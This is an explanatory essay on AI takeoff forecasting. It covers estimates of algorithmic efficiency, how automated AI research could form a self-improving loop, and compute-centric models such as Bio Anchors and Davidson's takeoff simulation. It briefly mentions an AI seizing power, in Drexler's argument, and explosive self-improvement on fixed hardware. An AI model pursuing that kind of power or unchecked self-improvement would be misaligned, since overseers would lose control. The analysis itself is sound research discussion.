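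Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, now expects ideas to matter more again. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) reports that he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research, 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and the years from 2026 another age of research. He runs a company that depends on this being true, but he also helped lead the age of scaling.

### How researchers estimate algorithmic efficiency

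Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If a new method reaches GPT-3's level with a third of the compute, efficiency has tripled. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so a developer who doubles physical compute and triples efficiency has six times as much effective compute.

Researchers can't measure this quantity from a single model, so they infer it from many. One method is to choose a level of capability, find the models that reached it with less compute than any before them, and measure how quickly the required compute fell. The other is to fit a formula that relates capability to compute and date.

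Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, mainly used the second method, on hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. They started from a formula like Chinchilla's and let the passing years increase the value of each weight and each token. In simplified form,

*L* = *E* + *A*/(*N* · e^(*nt*))^α + *B*/(*D* · e^(*dt*))^β,

where *t* is the time in years, and *n* and *d* are the rates at which better methods stretch the weights and the data. Since training compute is proportional to *N* × *D*, the compute needed for a given loss falls by a factor of e^(*n*+*d*) each year. The fit gave a factor of about 3, which means that the requirement halved roughly every eight months.

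For a while, other estimates seemed consistent with the eight-month figure. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists it alongside a guess of about fourfold a year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and a threefold estimate derived from the falling prices of open models. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) also estimated about threefold in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*.

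Other recent estimates are much higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combined scores from many tests into one scale of capability and obtained different rates with different methods. Aaron Scher looked at models from 2023 to 2025 in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Ho has since raised his guess to tenfold. Several of these figures include some post-training, the stages that follow pretraining (the main training on text) and include most of the learning by trial and error.

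| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | Stated range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 (95% interval, recalculated with later data) |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Mostly pretraining | About 3-fold | 2 to 40 (95%) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Mostly pretraining | 6-fold by the main method, 10- and 20-fold by two others | 2 to 50 (95%, main method) |
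| MIRI | Catching up with earlier models, including post-training | 16-fold (median) or 60-fold (weighted average) | 2 to 200 (80%, for a forecast of 20-fold) |
| Ho's guess for Epoch AI | All training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 (80%) |

These estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Scher estimates how quickly the compute needed to match an existing level of capability falls. A developer trying to match an existing model can train a small model on the output of a larger one, a technique called distillation, and most estimates leave out the compute that went into the larger model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of BERT's capabilities and needed only 3% of its training compute. Distillation helps much less when a developer wants to go beyond the best existing model, which an intelligence explosion requires.

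The data are also limited. Developers seldom publish how much compute they used, and tests soon become too easy to be useful for comparing models over many years. Ho's extreme example is GPT-5, which came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. Taken literally, a fivefold gain in a month compounds to a gain of 5¹², or about 244 million times, in a year. Scher, replying to readers of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, granted that leaving out proprietary models with unknown compute was a weakness, though he thought it made his figure too low.

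The fitted formulas have a different problem, which is that they assume every developer has equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill showed that if the developers with the most compute also have the best methods, or the worst, the formulas misattribute progress. Ho says the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower than his own paper estimated.

Even a correct figure may not measure better algorithms. Ho points out that the designs of GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 are not very different, yet the models came out almost six years apart, which at tenfold a year implies that the later one is about a million times more efficient. Beren Millidge, in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, argues that most of the progress not explained by compute comes from better training data. Patel and Han (2026), in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this by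 comparing changes in model design with changes in data between 2019 and 2025. The data changed from about 9 billion tokens of web pages linked on Reddit to much larger collections filtered by a trained classifier. In their test the changes in data helped more, though they called it naive to conclude that all the work on models had mattered much less.

It matters for takeoff which explanation is right. An AI could write and filter training data on existing chips without any deep insight. But someone would still have to show that the gains continue once the easy filtering is done.

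### Gains that grow with scale

All of these estimates come from comparing models that other people built for other purposes. Gundlach and colleagues instead ran their own training experiments on a small modern language model with 3.6 million weights. They replaced one component at a time with an older version and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

Most of the components that Gundlach and colleagues tested made little difference. A newer way of encoding each token's position cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.44. Rescaling the network's internal signals before each layer's calculation, instead of after it, cut it by a factor of 1.87. The learning-rate schedules, which set how large the training adjustments are at each stage, differed by less than 5%. The savings also overlapped, so four changes whose separate gains multiply to 3.55 gave only 1.33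 when made together. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The engine would probably work worse there than in a Model T, so the test would exaggerate how much the modern engine contributes.

They then tested whether the gains change with the amount of compute by training networks with about 1.6 million to 29 million weights, using two architectures. The older one, the LSTM (long short-term memory network), processes text one token at a time and carries a summary forward. The Transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, lets every token draw directly on earlier ones and is the basis of modern language models.

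For each architecture, the part of the loss that training can remove fell in proportion to *C*^−α, where *C* is training compute. The exponent α was 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Setting the two losses equal shows how much more compute the LSTM needs:

*C*(LSTM) / *C*(Transformer) ∝ *C*(Transformer)^(0.093/0.067 − 1) ≈ *C*(Transformer)^0.39.

Each tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplies the Transformer's advantage by about 2.4. In the experiments, the advantage rose from 7.9-fold at a fairly high loss to 29-fold at a lower one. At the compute developers used in 2017, the extrapolated advantage was about 77-fold. The advantage of a modern Transformer over one with older components hardly changed with scale.

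Chinchilla's correction to Kaplan's advice on how to divide compute between weights and data was a second gain that depended on scale. The two recipes gave similar results at the sizes Kaplan and colleagues had tested, but Chinchilla's did increasingly better at larger sizes. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this gain from Chinchilla's formula and did not test it by training models.

Extrapolated to the compute of 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the gain from switching from the LSTM to a Transformer that followed Kaplan's advice was 352-fold. Correcting that advice multiplied the gain by 3.7, and everything else included multiplied it by 2.6. The total is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year, and the first two gains, which depend on scale, supply 88% of it in logarithmic terms. Ho and colleagues found a gain of 22,000-fold, about 6.5 times as large. Better data, untested innovations or errors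 in the extrapolation could account for the difference.

Cunningham and colleagues read the paper as showing efficiency gains of about 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) shows a similar contrast, using figures from an earlier version of the paper. Efficiency rose 21,400-fold by 2025 with compute growing as it did, but only 155-fold with compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Over about twelve years, that is 2.3-fold and 1.5-fold a year. Forethought counts from 2017 and so gets faster rates, with efficiency doubling every 7 months in the first case and every 13 in the second. Gundlach's later post, *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, put algorithmic progress at around 1.6-fold a year with data and model size fixed.

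The extrapolation is the weak point, because Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight chips, and the 2023 frontier used more than 10,000 times as much compute as their largest runs. Changing the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction gives a total between 485-fold and 35,860-fold, instead of 3,360-fold. Researchers have also spent far more effort tuning Transformers than LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might scale better than theirs did. The finding that two changes account for most of the measured gain held up in their checks and is more reliable than any of the totals.

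The paper may also understate how much depends on scale. Its 2.6-fold remainder includes a fixed factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Forethought cites two studies in which this advantage also grew with compute, to 7-fold in one and 20-fold in the other. The benefit of learning by trial and error may grow with compute too, because a model has to succeed sometimes before training can reinforce its successes. Nobody has measured this as carefully as the gains in pretraining.

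### How much of the growth comes from ideas?

If compute grows 4.5-fold a year and efficiency 3-fold, effective compute grows 13.5-fold. Because the two factors multiply, the natural way to divide the credit is by their logarithms:

ln 3 / (ln 3 + ln 4.5) = 1.10 / (1.10 + 1.50) = 42%.

On these figures, efficiency supplies about 42% of the growth and compute 58%. If efficiency grew 1.5-fold a year, its share would be 21%, and if it grew 10-fold, its share would be 60%.

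The division assumes that efficiency would have grown as quickly if compute had stood still. Gundlach and colleagues show why this assumption can fail. If developers keep one design, a mixture-of-experts Transformer, and only add compute at the historical rate, its efficiency relative to an LSTM appears to grow by about 63% a year, even though nobody has invented anything. Its efficiency relative to an ordinary Transformer does not grow at all, if its advantage really is a fixed factor of 2.

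If a measured gain of 3-fold a year included such a 1.63-fold part, new ideas would account for the remaining 1.84-fold gain. The 42% would then split into 23% from new ideas and 19% from using an old idea at a larger scale. That 19% can't be credited to compute or ideas alone, because it depends on both the extra compute and the Transformer.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes the same problem with a graph of capability against the logarithm of compute. The usual assumption is that better algorithms shift the line without changing its slope, so they help equally at every compute budget. If better algorithms also make the line steeper, developers with more compute gain more. In 2024, Ho and colleagues judged such changes in slope negligible because their data showed little sign of them. But their statistical models were not built to test for these changes, and compute rose over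 time in their data.

Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme example to show what this could mean for an AI that improves its own algorithms. The usual model is *C* = *A* × *T*, where *C* is capability, *A* is algorithmic efficiency and *T* is training compute. With *T* fixed, capability can rise as long as *A* does. In their example, *C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, so better algorithms help only until *A* reaches *T*. If *T* is 100, capability stops at 10,000, and the AI would need more compute to benefit from any better algorithms it found.

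They also offer another explanation of the history. Researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected compute to keep growing and looked for ones that would benefit. An AI that had to improve itself on a fixed set of chips would have a reason to look for a different kind, as academic laboratories with little compute already do to some extent. The argument is plausible, but the past offers little evidence about how much such a search would find, since the developers with the most researchers have rarely had to work with fixed compute.

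Scale can also affect which ideas people recognize. At 10¹⁵ FLOP, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM was only six- to eightfold, whereas with a lot of compute even a badly built Transformer would obviously beat an LSTM. Another method might look worse than its rivals until it is tested with much more compute, so an AI confined to small trials could reject the idea it needed. Forethought concludes that dependence on scale can count for or against an explosion on fixed hardware. This dependence lowers the estimate of how fast algorithms have improved without more compute, but it also means that the much larger stock of chips available in the future could make many unexplored algorithms worth using.

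Ho thinks that very large gains at fixed compute are probably hard to find, since researchers would otherwise have found them. That inference is reasonable for human researchers but weaker for a much larger number of fast artificial ones. After weighing the evidence on scale, he considered a software-driven explosion less likely than before. He still gave roughly a 15% chance that automated AI research would lead to five orders of magnitude of software progress in a single year. At a rate of threefold a year, that much progress would take more than ten years.

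## How did automated AI research replace the self-rewriting program?

Ho's 15% is for a future in which AI systems do a developer's research, and none of them has to rewrite its own code. The improvement is in the whole research process, which consists of many copies of a model, the people who still work with them, their experiments and the chips. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) had already attributed to Good and several later writers the hypothesis that AI programs will be able to replace people in almost every field, including AI research, and will then design their successors. This hypothesis differs from seed AI in what the work consists of and what can slow it down, but the two were easy to treat as the same idea because AI improves AI in both.

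### Researchers that can be copied

According to Salamon (2011), a program that can do a researcher's job has two advantages over the researcher. Its owners can copy it, and it can run faster on faster hardware, whereas a brain runs at a fixed rate.

In *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010), Shulman and Sandberg examined the common forecast that processors more powerful than the human brain will become cheap within several decades, and that human-level software will follow within another two decades. In *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), his summary of their talk, Sandberg explained why the software might not follow. Hardware had become a billion times more powerful since 1970, and computer science had 20 times as many people, but AI had improved far less. He suspected the cause was serial bottlenecks, steps that have to happen one after another. An experiment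 must finish before anyone can build on its result, and 10,000 people working for one year probably can't match 1,000 people working for ten.

The force of the explosion then depends on when the software arrives. If it arrives early, the first human-level AI will need nearly all the hardware its builders can afford. They won't be able to run many more copies, so at first the explosion can grow only as fast as the supply of hardware. If the software arrives late, there will be far more hardware than one such AI needs, which is called a hardware overhang. The builders could run many copies at once, or faster or larger versions, and the explosion would be sudden. In this account, AI automates the researcher's job, and the available hardware limits how much research it can do. The explosion doesn't require a single unified agent, because extra hardware can be used to run more copies as easily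 as a better one.

If serial bottlenecks held back 10,000 people, though, they would also hold back a million copies. Running the copies faster shortens the thinking but not the wait for an experiment. Deep learning also weakened the assumption that if the software came early, there would be little hardware to run it on. Training a model takes far more compute than running it, so a developer with just enough chips to train its first automated researcher could already run a very large number of copies. The cluster in the hypothetical 72-day training run delivers 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a second. A model that uses 400 billion weights for each token needs about 8 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, or two operations per weight. Running a model uses chips less efficiently than training does, but even at a tenth of the training rate the cluster would produce 10 million tokens a second, enough for 100,000 copies writing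 100 tokens a second each.

In another 2010 paper, which Yudkowsky later quoted, Sandberg pointed out "a notable lack of models of how an intelligence explosion could occur". No one had described in much detail how the copies would divide the work of AI research, either.

### Drexler's recursion without a self-modifying agent

Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave such a description in response to the picture in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019) called a summary of the field's thinking at the time. In that picture, a single agent with goals in the world contains everything needed to develop AI and applies it to itself.

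In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that a self-rewriting agent has no natural role in AI research. He reasoned that if AI keeps advancing, it will gradually automate and speed up all human tasks, including the parts of AI research that people still do. AI research also consists of loosely connected jobs, such as designing training algorithms, building benchmarks and designing chips, and none of them needs a system that can do everything.

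By 2017, programs could already search for better network designs and training rules within a range people had defined. Drexler expected fundamental innovations to depend on human insight for some time, but thought even narrow automation could greatly speed up testing people's ideas. He called the eventual result "comprehensive AI services", a collection of systems that do particular tasks, including developing new services. In an earlier talk, *Reframing Superintelligence* (EA Global, 2018), he described AI technology as a whole advancing "at AI speed", with no agent striving to make itself more intelligent.

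Each system in this process can stay fixed while it works. Drexler's example was a human expert who can no longer form long-term memories but still finds brilliant solutions. A trained model with frozen weights can likewise do research without learning anything, because the research produces a different system. Drexler thought this was also the better way to build products. A maker of self-driving cars can collect experience from all its cars, train a new version centrally, test it and send it out, without any car modifying itself. He added that an AI able to rebuild itself would be good at AI development before it was good at seizing power, so its developers would probably use it for ordinary research first.

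The most serious reply to Drexler is about competition. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), Gwern argued that systems that choose their own actions will outperform systems that only answer requests, because they can also choose what to learn from and what to compute. Research requires many such choices, such as deciding which of a thousand possible experiments should get computing time, noticing when a failed run points to a better idea, and remembering that idea weeks later. A company that leaves these decisions to people can move only as fast as they do, so it has an incentive to hand them to an AI, which would make that AI an agent. Developers have already gone some way in this direction by training general models on a very wide range of data and letting them work for hours with tools, rather than building a large catalogue of narrow services.

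This is a good argument against Drexler's view that general agents offer no compelling value. He himself thought that people would probably build them unless someone prevented it, and he saw no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents. But the argument doesn't refute his claim about recursion, since an agent can spend a month improving the next model without modifying itself.

Drexler's argument also gives little basis for predicting how fast AI development would go. He thought its pace would have "no obvious limits", but AI can speed up every research task and still speed up some much more than others. If writing code becomes a thousand times faster and experiments only twice as fast, experiments will take up most of the time.

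### From all of science to AI research alone

Holden Karnofsky, who then co-led the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, described an even broader kind of automation in *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), part of a series of blog posts. He used the name PASTA (Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement) for AI that can do all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. PASTA could be a single system or a collection of systems, because he defined it by the work it can do.

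Karnofsky expected PASTA to restore an old feedback loop in economic growth. For much of history, more people had more ideas, the ideas raised production, and higher production supported more people. The loop broke when richer societies stopped having more children. AI researchers could restart it, because a richer society can build more computers and run more copies of them. But PASTA covers all of science, so its pace would depend partly on drug trials, factories and other physical processes that take time no matter how many researchers there are.

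Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that automating AI research alone would be enough to cause an intelligence explosion. AI researchers read papers, think of ideas, write code and interpret results. They can do all of this on a computer, so automating their work would not require better robots. He expected developers to have enough chips by about 2027 to run the equivalent of around 100 million human researchers, as separate copies of a model working in parallel.

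Aschenbrenner considered limited compute for experiments the most important bottleneck, so he did not assume that progress would speed up in proportion to the number of researchers. He thought a tenfold speed-up was plausible. Algorithmic progress was running at about half an order of magnitude a year, so a tenfold speed-up would give five orders of magnitude in one year, an outcome to which Ho gave a 15% chance. Aschenbrenner was optimistic because he thought automated researchers could use scarce compute better by thinking harder before each experiment, making fewer mistakes and learning more from small trials. Good human researchers do these things too, but nobody had measured how much these methods would help, so the tenfold figure is a judgement.

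Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson set a stricter test in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They considered AI systems that automate all of AI research and development, from choosing questions to testing new models, and asked whether progress would keep speeding up if the number of chips stayed fixed. This scenario, too, doesn't require a single agent. The main limit is that improvements become harder to find, so they estimated whether AI systems would get better at research fast enough to make up for this.

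Between 2021 and 2025, the proposed process for an intelligence explosion narrowed from automating all of science to automating AI research, and then to automating AI research on a fixed set of chips. Each step removed some physical delays, and compute for experiments became a more important limit.

### One pass through the new loop

Suppose an AI researcher thinks a model would learn more from the same training run if it saw the easiest texts first. Testing this idea and using the result takes six steps.

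| Step | Labour | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| Propose an idea | AI copies or people study earlier results and suggest a change | Inference, to run the copies |
| Write the code | AI copies or people change the order of the training data | Inference, plus brief tests for bugs |
| Run experiments | Little, mostly setting up and watching the runs | Experimental compute, to train small models with and without the change |
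| Interpret the results | AI copies or people judge whether the gain is real and will last at full size | Inference, and more experimental compute if the answer is unclear |
| Train a successor | Some, to combine many changes and fix problems during the run | Training compute, often for weeks or months |
| Deploy it as researchers | People or AI systems test the new model and give it work | Inference, to run the new copies |

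In a laboratory with only human researchers, hiring another person takes no chips away from experiments. Once copies of an AI do the research, labour also uses compute. If the laboratory uses half of a fixed cluster to run these researchers, only half is left for testing their ideas and training the next model. More copies can then mean fewer experiments for each copy.

Some improvements do not need all six steps. A better scaffold, or a cheaper way to run the current model, does not require training a successor, and the laboratory can keep testing ideas while other improvements wait for the next training run. People can take part at any step, and if they must approve each training run, their decisions are part of the loop.

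### How much of seed AI is left?

The new loop keeps parts of all four premises behind seed AI. The training code, data and experimental results now have to be legible, rather than the weights. Revising a scaffold still takes little time and compute, but the same is often not true of the training method.

Insight is still scarce, but it no longer has to come as one deep discovery about how minds work. Drexler quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, as saying that a number of slightly new ideas can have a big effect if they work well together. This resembles Hanson's thousands of small insights, and AI copies could be the large community he thought was needed to find them. The copies would still have to get most of their insights from experiments, so the question is how much the additional researchers can discover when compute is limited.

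Eth and Davidson's version, in which the stock of chips stays fixed, keeps the premise that existing hardware is enough. Automated AI research in general does not depend on that premise, since AI systems could also help design chips or earn the money to buy more of them.

The new loop is closer to Good's machine than to Yudkowsky's seed AI. In Good's version, too, the designer and its product could be separate, and hardware and money mattered. But he started with a machine that was better than people at everything, whereas automated AI research could begin with systems that are good only at AI research, with people doing whatever the systems can't. The new loop still includes Yudkowsky's idea of strong self-improvement, because better models would be better at producing the next ones.

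### Why full automation need not produce an explosion

Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design better machines. Cunningham and colleagues reject this inference. Ideas may become harder to find faster than AI researchers become better at finding them. Their definitions help to separate four things that people often call recursive self-improvement:

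- Under partial automation, AI systems do some of the research tasks and people do the rest.
- Under full automation, AI systems do all the work. Cunningham and colleagues define "R&D automatability" as the point at which AI can make improvements on its own that are at least as good as those of human researchers, at the same cost. A laboratory could reach that point and still employ people, because of regulation or because it is slow to change.
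- Self-sustaining acceleration means that AI progress keeps speeding up with no growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs.
- In an intelligence explosion, in their strict mathematical sense, AI capabilities become infinite in a finite time. Many other writers use the term more loosely, for something closer to self-sustaining acceleration.

Full automation is neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for self-sustaining acceleration. The definition rules out growth in the human workforce, but a constant number of people could still take part. Partial automation can produce a brief spurt. If a training method has two parts that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them, overall efficiency can at most double unless the other part improves too.

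Cunningham and colleagues use an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that results from a 1% change in another, to tell whether progress will accelerate. In their model, higher algorithmic efficiency changes how hard further improvements are to find and makes the AI systems that look for them more capable. Progress accelerates if the two effects together raise the rate of discovery by more than 1% for each 1% rise in efficiency. If the increase is smaller, progress slows unless outside inputs grow. Without help from AI, this elasticity has been well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, which is why steady progress there has needed more and more research.

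A hypothetical laboratory shows what this means. Its stock of chips is fixed, and AI copies have just taken over all of its research. With human researchers, it needed eight months to double its algorithmic efficiency. With AI copies, the first doubling takes two months of research. Each doubling also doubles the amount of research the copies do in a month, because they become cheaper to run or better at their work. But each doubling takes more research to find than the one before, and how much more decides what happens:

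| Research needed for each doubling | Months for the first four doublings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times as much as for the last | 2, 3, 4.5, 6.8 | Progress slows down |
| 2 times as much | 2, 2, 2, 2 | Steady exponential growth |
| 1.5 times as much | 2, 1.5, 1.1, 0.8 | Explosion in the strict sense |
| 1.5 times as much, plus a month of experiments that cannot go any faster | 3, 2.5, 2.1, 1.8 | Acceleration without a strict explosion |

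In the first case, the laboratory is fully automated and makes three doublings in less than ten months. But progress slows, and the fifth doubling takes about ten months, longer than a doubling took with human researchers. In Cunningham and colleagues' terms, the total elasticity is about 0.4 in this case, exactly 1 in the second and about 1.4 in the third.

In the third case, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before. Even infinitely many doublings would take only eight months in total, so on paper efficiency becomes infinite by then. A real laboratory would reach some limit first. In the fourth case, progress always speeds up, but no doubling can take less than a month, so efficiency stays finite at every date. Twelve doublings a year would still improve efficiency more than 4,000-fold, so an acceleration can matter a great deal without meeting the strict definition of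 an explosion.

All four results also depend on how much the AI researchers' output grows when algorithms improve. If each doubling of efficiency raised their monthly output by only 40% instead of 100%, each doubling in the third case would take about 7% longer than the last, so progress would slow instead of accelerating.

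## How do compute-centric models estimate the speed of takeoff?

To estimate how fast takeoff would be, a forecaster has to know how much better AI must get before it can do all of a researcher's work, and how quickly it will improve until then. Several influential models since 2020 have measured both in compute.

### A training requirement from biology

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, forecast when developers would be able to train transformative AI, which she defined as AI with at least as large an effect as the Industrial Revolution. Her report, commonly called Bio Anchors, combined three estimates: how many FLOP it would take to train such an AI with 2020 algorithms, how quickly better algorithms would lower that number, and how quickly the largest training run would grow as chips became cheaper and budgets rose. In her model, transformative AI becomes possible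 once the largest training run reaches the required number of FLOP.

Cotra took her estimates of the requirement, the "anchors", from living things:

- The lifetime anchor is the computation a brain does between birth and adulthood, about 10²⁴ FLOP.
- The evolution anchor is all the computation that animals' nervous systems have done since the first neurons, about 10⁴¹ FLOP.
- The genome anchor assumes a network with about as many weights as the human genome has bytes.
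- Three neural-network anchors assume a network that does about as much calculation per second as a brain, and use trends from machine learning to estimate how much data it would need. They differ in horizon length, which is how long the network has to think for each training example. If an example takes a month instead of ten seconds, training takes about 260,000 times as much compute.

Cotra gave each anchor a weight. The resulting median was about 10³⁵ FLOP, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*.

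A rough calculation shows how the three estimates combine. In the early 2020s, a chip delivering 10¹⁴ FLOP a second cost about a dollar an hour to rent, so a dollar bought 3.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. At that price, 10³⁵ FLOP would cost about 280 quadrillion dollars, or 2,800 years of the world's economic output. If the requirement halves and the compute a dollar buys doubles every 2.5 years, each changes about 4,100-fold over 30 years, and the cost falls to around 17 billion dollars. These rates are close to Cotra's assumptions, and her median date was about 2050.

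The main objection is that biology may not be a guide to how much compute is needed. The anchors span 17 orders of magnitude, and nobody has a theory of brains and neural networks good enough to choose between them. Yudkowsky argues that a program need not use computation the way a brain does, and this objection applies to every anchor. The lifetime anchor already looks too low for current methods, since GPT-4 took at least that much compute to train and could not do everything a person can.

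Because available compute grows exponentially, an error in the compute requirement changes the date less than one might expect. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, calculated that raising the requirement a million-fold, from 10³³ to 10³⁹ FLOP, moves the Bio Anchors date from 2043 to 2062. A 19-year shift matters a lot for planning, but a forecaster can be wrong by several orders of magnitude and still get the right decade or an adjacent one.

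### From 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks

Bio Anchors gives a date but no speed of takeoff, because it doesn't model AI accelerating research before that date. Davidson extended it to include the work that less capable AI systems would do before then. He defines takeoff as starting when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and ending when it could readily automate all of them.

A cognitive task is any part of a job that the brain does or that someone could do remotely, so it includes a plumber's decision about how to fix a leak. Each task counts in proportion to what people earned for it in 2020. "Readily" means that firms could switch to AI profitably, and within a year if they made it a priority. "Automate" means that AI can do the task and that there are enough chips to replace everyone who does it. A single AI that writes good emails can perform the task of writing emails,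 but to automate it, AI systems must be able to write as many as people do now.

The choice of 20% is fairly arbitrary. Davidson thought that one success, such as self-driving cars, might be enough to reach 5%, and that AI might already be transforming the economy at 50%. He estimated that AI at the 20% level could add about $10 trillion a year to world output if firms used it wherever it was profitable.

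These estimates concern what AI could do. In the blog post *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson guessed that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of tasks to being able to do all of them, but about ten years to go from actually doing 20% to doing more than 95%. Other writers use "takeoff" for other intervals. For Bostrom it is the time from human-level AI to superintelligence, which Davidson expected to take less than a year. The AI researcher Paul Christiano defined a slow takeoff by economic output. In his definition, quoted in *Takeoff speeds report*, the full version of Davidson's study, world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year.

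### How far AI has to go

Davidson calculated the length of takeoff as a distance divided by a speed. The distance is what he called the effective FLOP gap, which is how many times more effective compute it takes to train AI that can readily perform all cognitive tasks than AI that can perform 20% of them. His best guess was 10,000-fold, or four orders of magnitude, but he considered anything from about 10-fold to 100-million-fold plausible. He had several kinds of evidence:

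| Evidence | Reasoning | Gap in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Limits of AI in 2023 | A 300-fold scale-up of the best systems, to about 10²⁷ effective FLOP, would probably not be enough for 20% of tasks, and he put the requirement for all tasks at 10³⁶ | Less than 9 |
| Language models | GPT-3 took about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and two more improvements of that size might be enough to cross the gap | About 5 |
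| Human brains | People with 10% larger brains score about 5 IQ points higher on average, so a brain ten times as large might gain 120 points; a model ten times as large takes about 100 times the compute to train | About 2 |
| Horizon length | The first 20% of tasks might need only training examples that last seconds, and the hardest tasks might need examples that last months | More than 5 |
| Reorganising work | Automating part of a job often means redesigning the rest, so AI that can easily take over part of a job may almost be able to take over all of it | Smaller |

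None of this is strong evidence. Davidson himself called the extrapolation from brain size heroic, and it treats intelligence as a single scale. AI systems are far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others, so they might automate 20% of tasks long before they could automate the rest. Davidson suggests that people may have already used simpler machines to automate more than 80% of the cognitive tasks of 1700, when most people worked in farming, though those methods would never have reached 100%.

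The speed is how fast effective compute grows in the largest training run:

effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent.

Davidson assumed that investors would "wake up" once AI could automate about 6% of tasks. After that, he expected the world's spending on compute to double about every three years, software (algorithmic efficiency) about every 2.2 years, and compute per dollar about every three years at first and then faster. Because these three factors multiply, their growth rates add up to roughly 0.4 orders of magnitude a year. A developer can go faster for a while by using a larger share of the world's AI chips for its largest run, but that share can't grow forever.

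### From eight years to three

Suppose that the larger share of chips covers one of the four orders of magnitude. The other three, at 0.4 a year, take 7.5 years. The average speed is then a little over 0.5 a year, and with rounded figures Davidson's first estimate is

4 orders of magnitude ÷ 0.5 orders of magnitude a year = 8 years.

This estimate leaves out any help from AI. It describes a world in which developers build increasingly capable systems but use them only for demonstrations.

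He then ran a detailed simulation, the Full Takeoff Model, which treats human investment more carefully. For example, it accounts for the time factories need to start making a new chip design and for the work researchers duplicate when they work in parallel. With these and other complications, but still without any help from AI, takeoff lasts about 12 years.

Adding automation reduces this to about 5 years. In Davidson's central case, AI trained with 10³² effective FLOP can perform 20% of tasks, and AI trained with 10³⁶ can perform all of them. If AI takes over a fraction *f* of research tasks, researchers can concentrate on the remaining 1 − *f*, so each of those tasks gets 1/(1 − *f*) times as much human work. Research then speeds up by at least that factor, because AI does its share at least as fast as people did.

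AI systems can also do far more work on the automated tasks than people did. How much this speeds up research depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which is how easily extra work on one task can make up for too little on another. With Davidson's best guess for this elasticity, the speed-up is at most 1/(1 − *f*)³, where *f* is the fraction of tasks automated, however many AI systems there are. Research goes 1.25 to about 2 times as fast at 20% automation, 2 to 8 times as fast at 50%, and 4 to 64 times as fast at 75%. These are immediate effects, and later progress speeds up less because improvements become harder to find.

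A simple calculation shows why automation shortens takeoff by a factor of about 2.5. Suppose that *f* rises evenly from 20% to 100% as effective compute crosses the gap, and that progress goes exactly 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast as it would without AI. The crossing then takes 40% as long as it would without AI, because 1 − *f* averages 0.4 over the gap. The close match with the simulation is partly luck, since this calculation leaves out both the larger speed-ups and the diminishing returns. But it shows that most of the time saved comes near the end, when people have few tasks left.

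All these results use a single best guess for each input. To allow for uncertainty, Davidson used a Monte Carlo analysis, which runs a model many times with inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges. Epoch AI wrote the code and ran about 10,000 samples, as it describes in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*. The median takeoff took about 3 years.

First, some combinations of inputs were impossible. If full automation needs relatively little compute and the gap is wide, AI in 2023 should already have been able to do a noticeable share of all work, which it could not. Davidson drew new inputs in such cases, which lowered the median gap from 4 to 3.3 orders of magnitude and the median takeoff from 5 years to about 4. Second, AI research may be easier to automate than other work. By the time AI could do 20% of all cognitive tasks, it might already be doing, say, 40% of those in research.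 This shortened takeoff by about another year.

| Percentile | Simulation, all cognitive tasks | Simulation, software and hardware research only | Davidson's own judgement, all cognitive tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.8 years | 1.6 years | 0.3 years |
| 50th | 2.9 years | 4.3 years | 3 years |
| 90th | 12.5 years | 14.6 years | 20 years |

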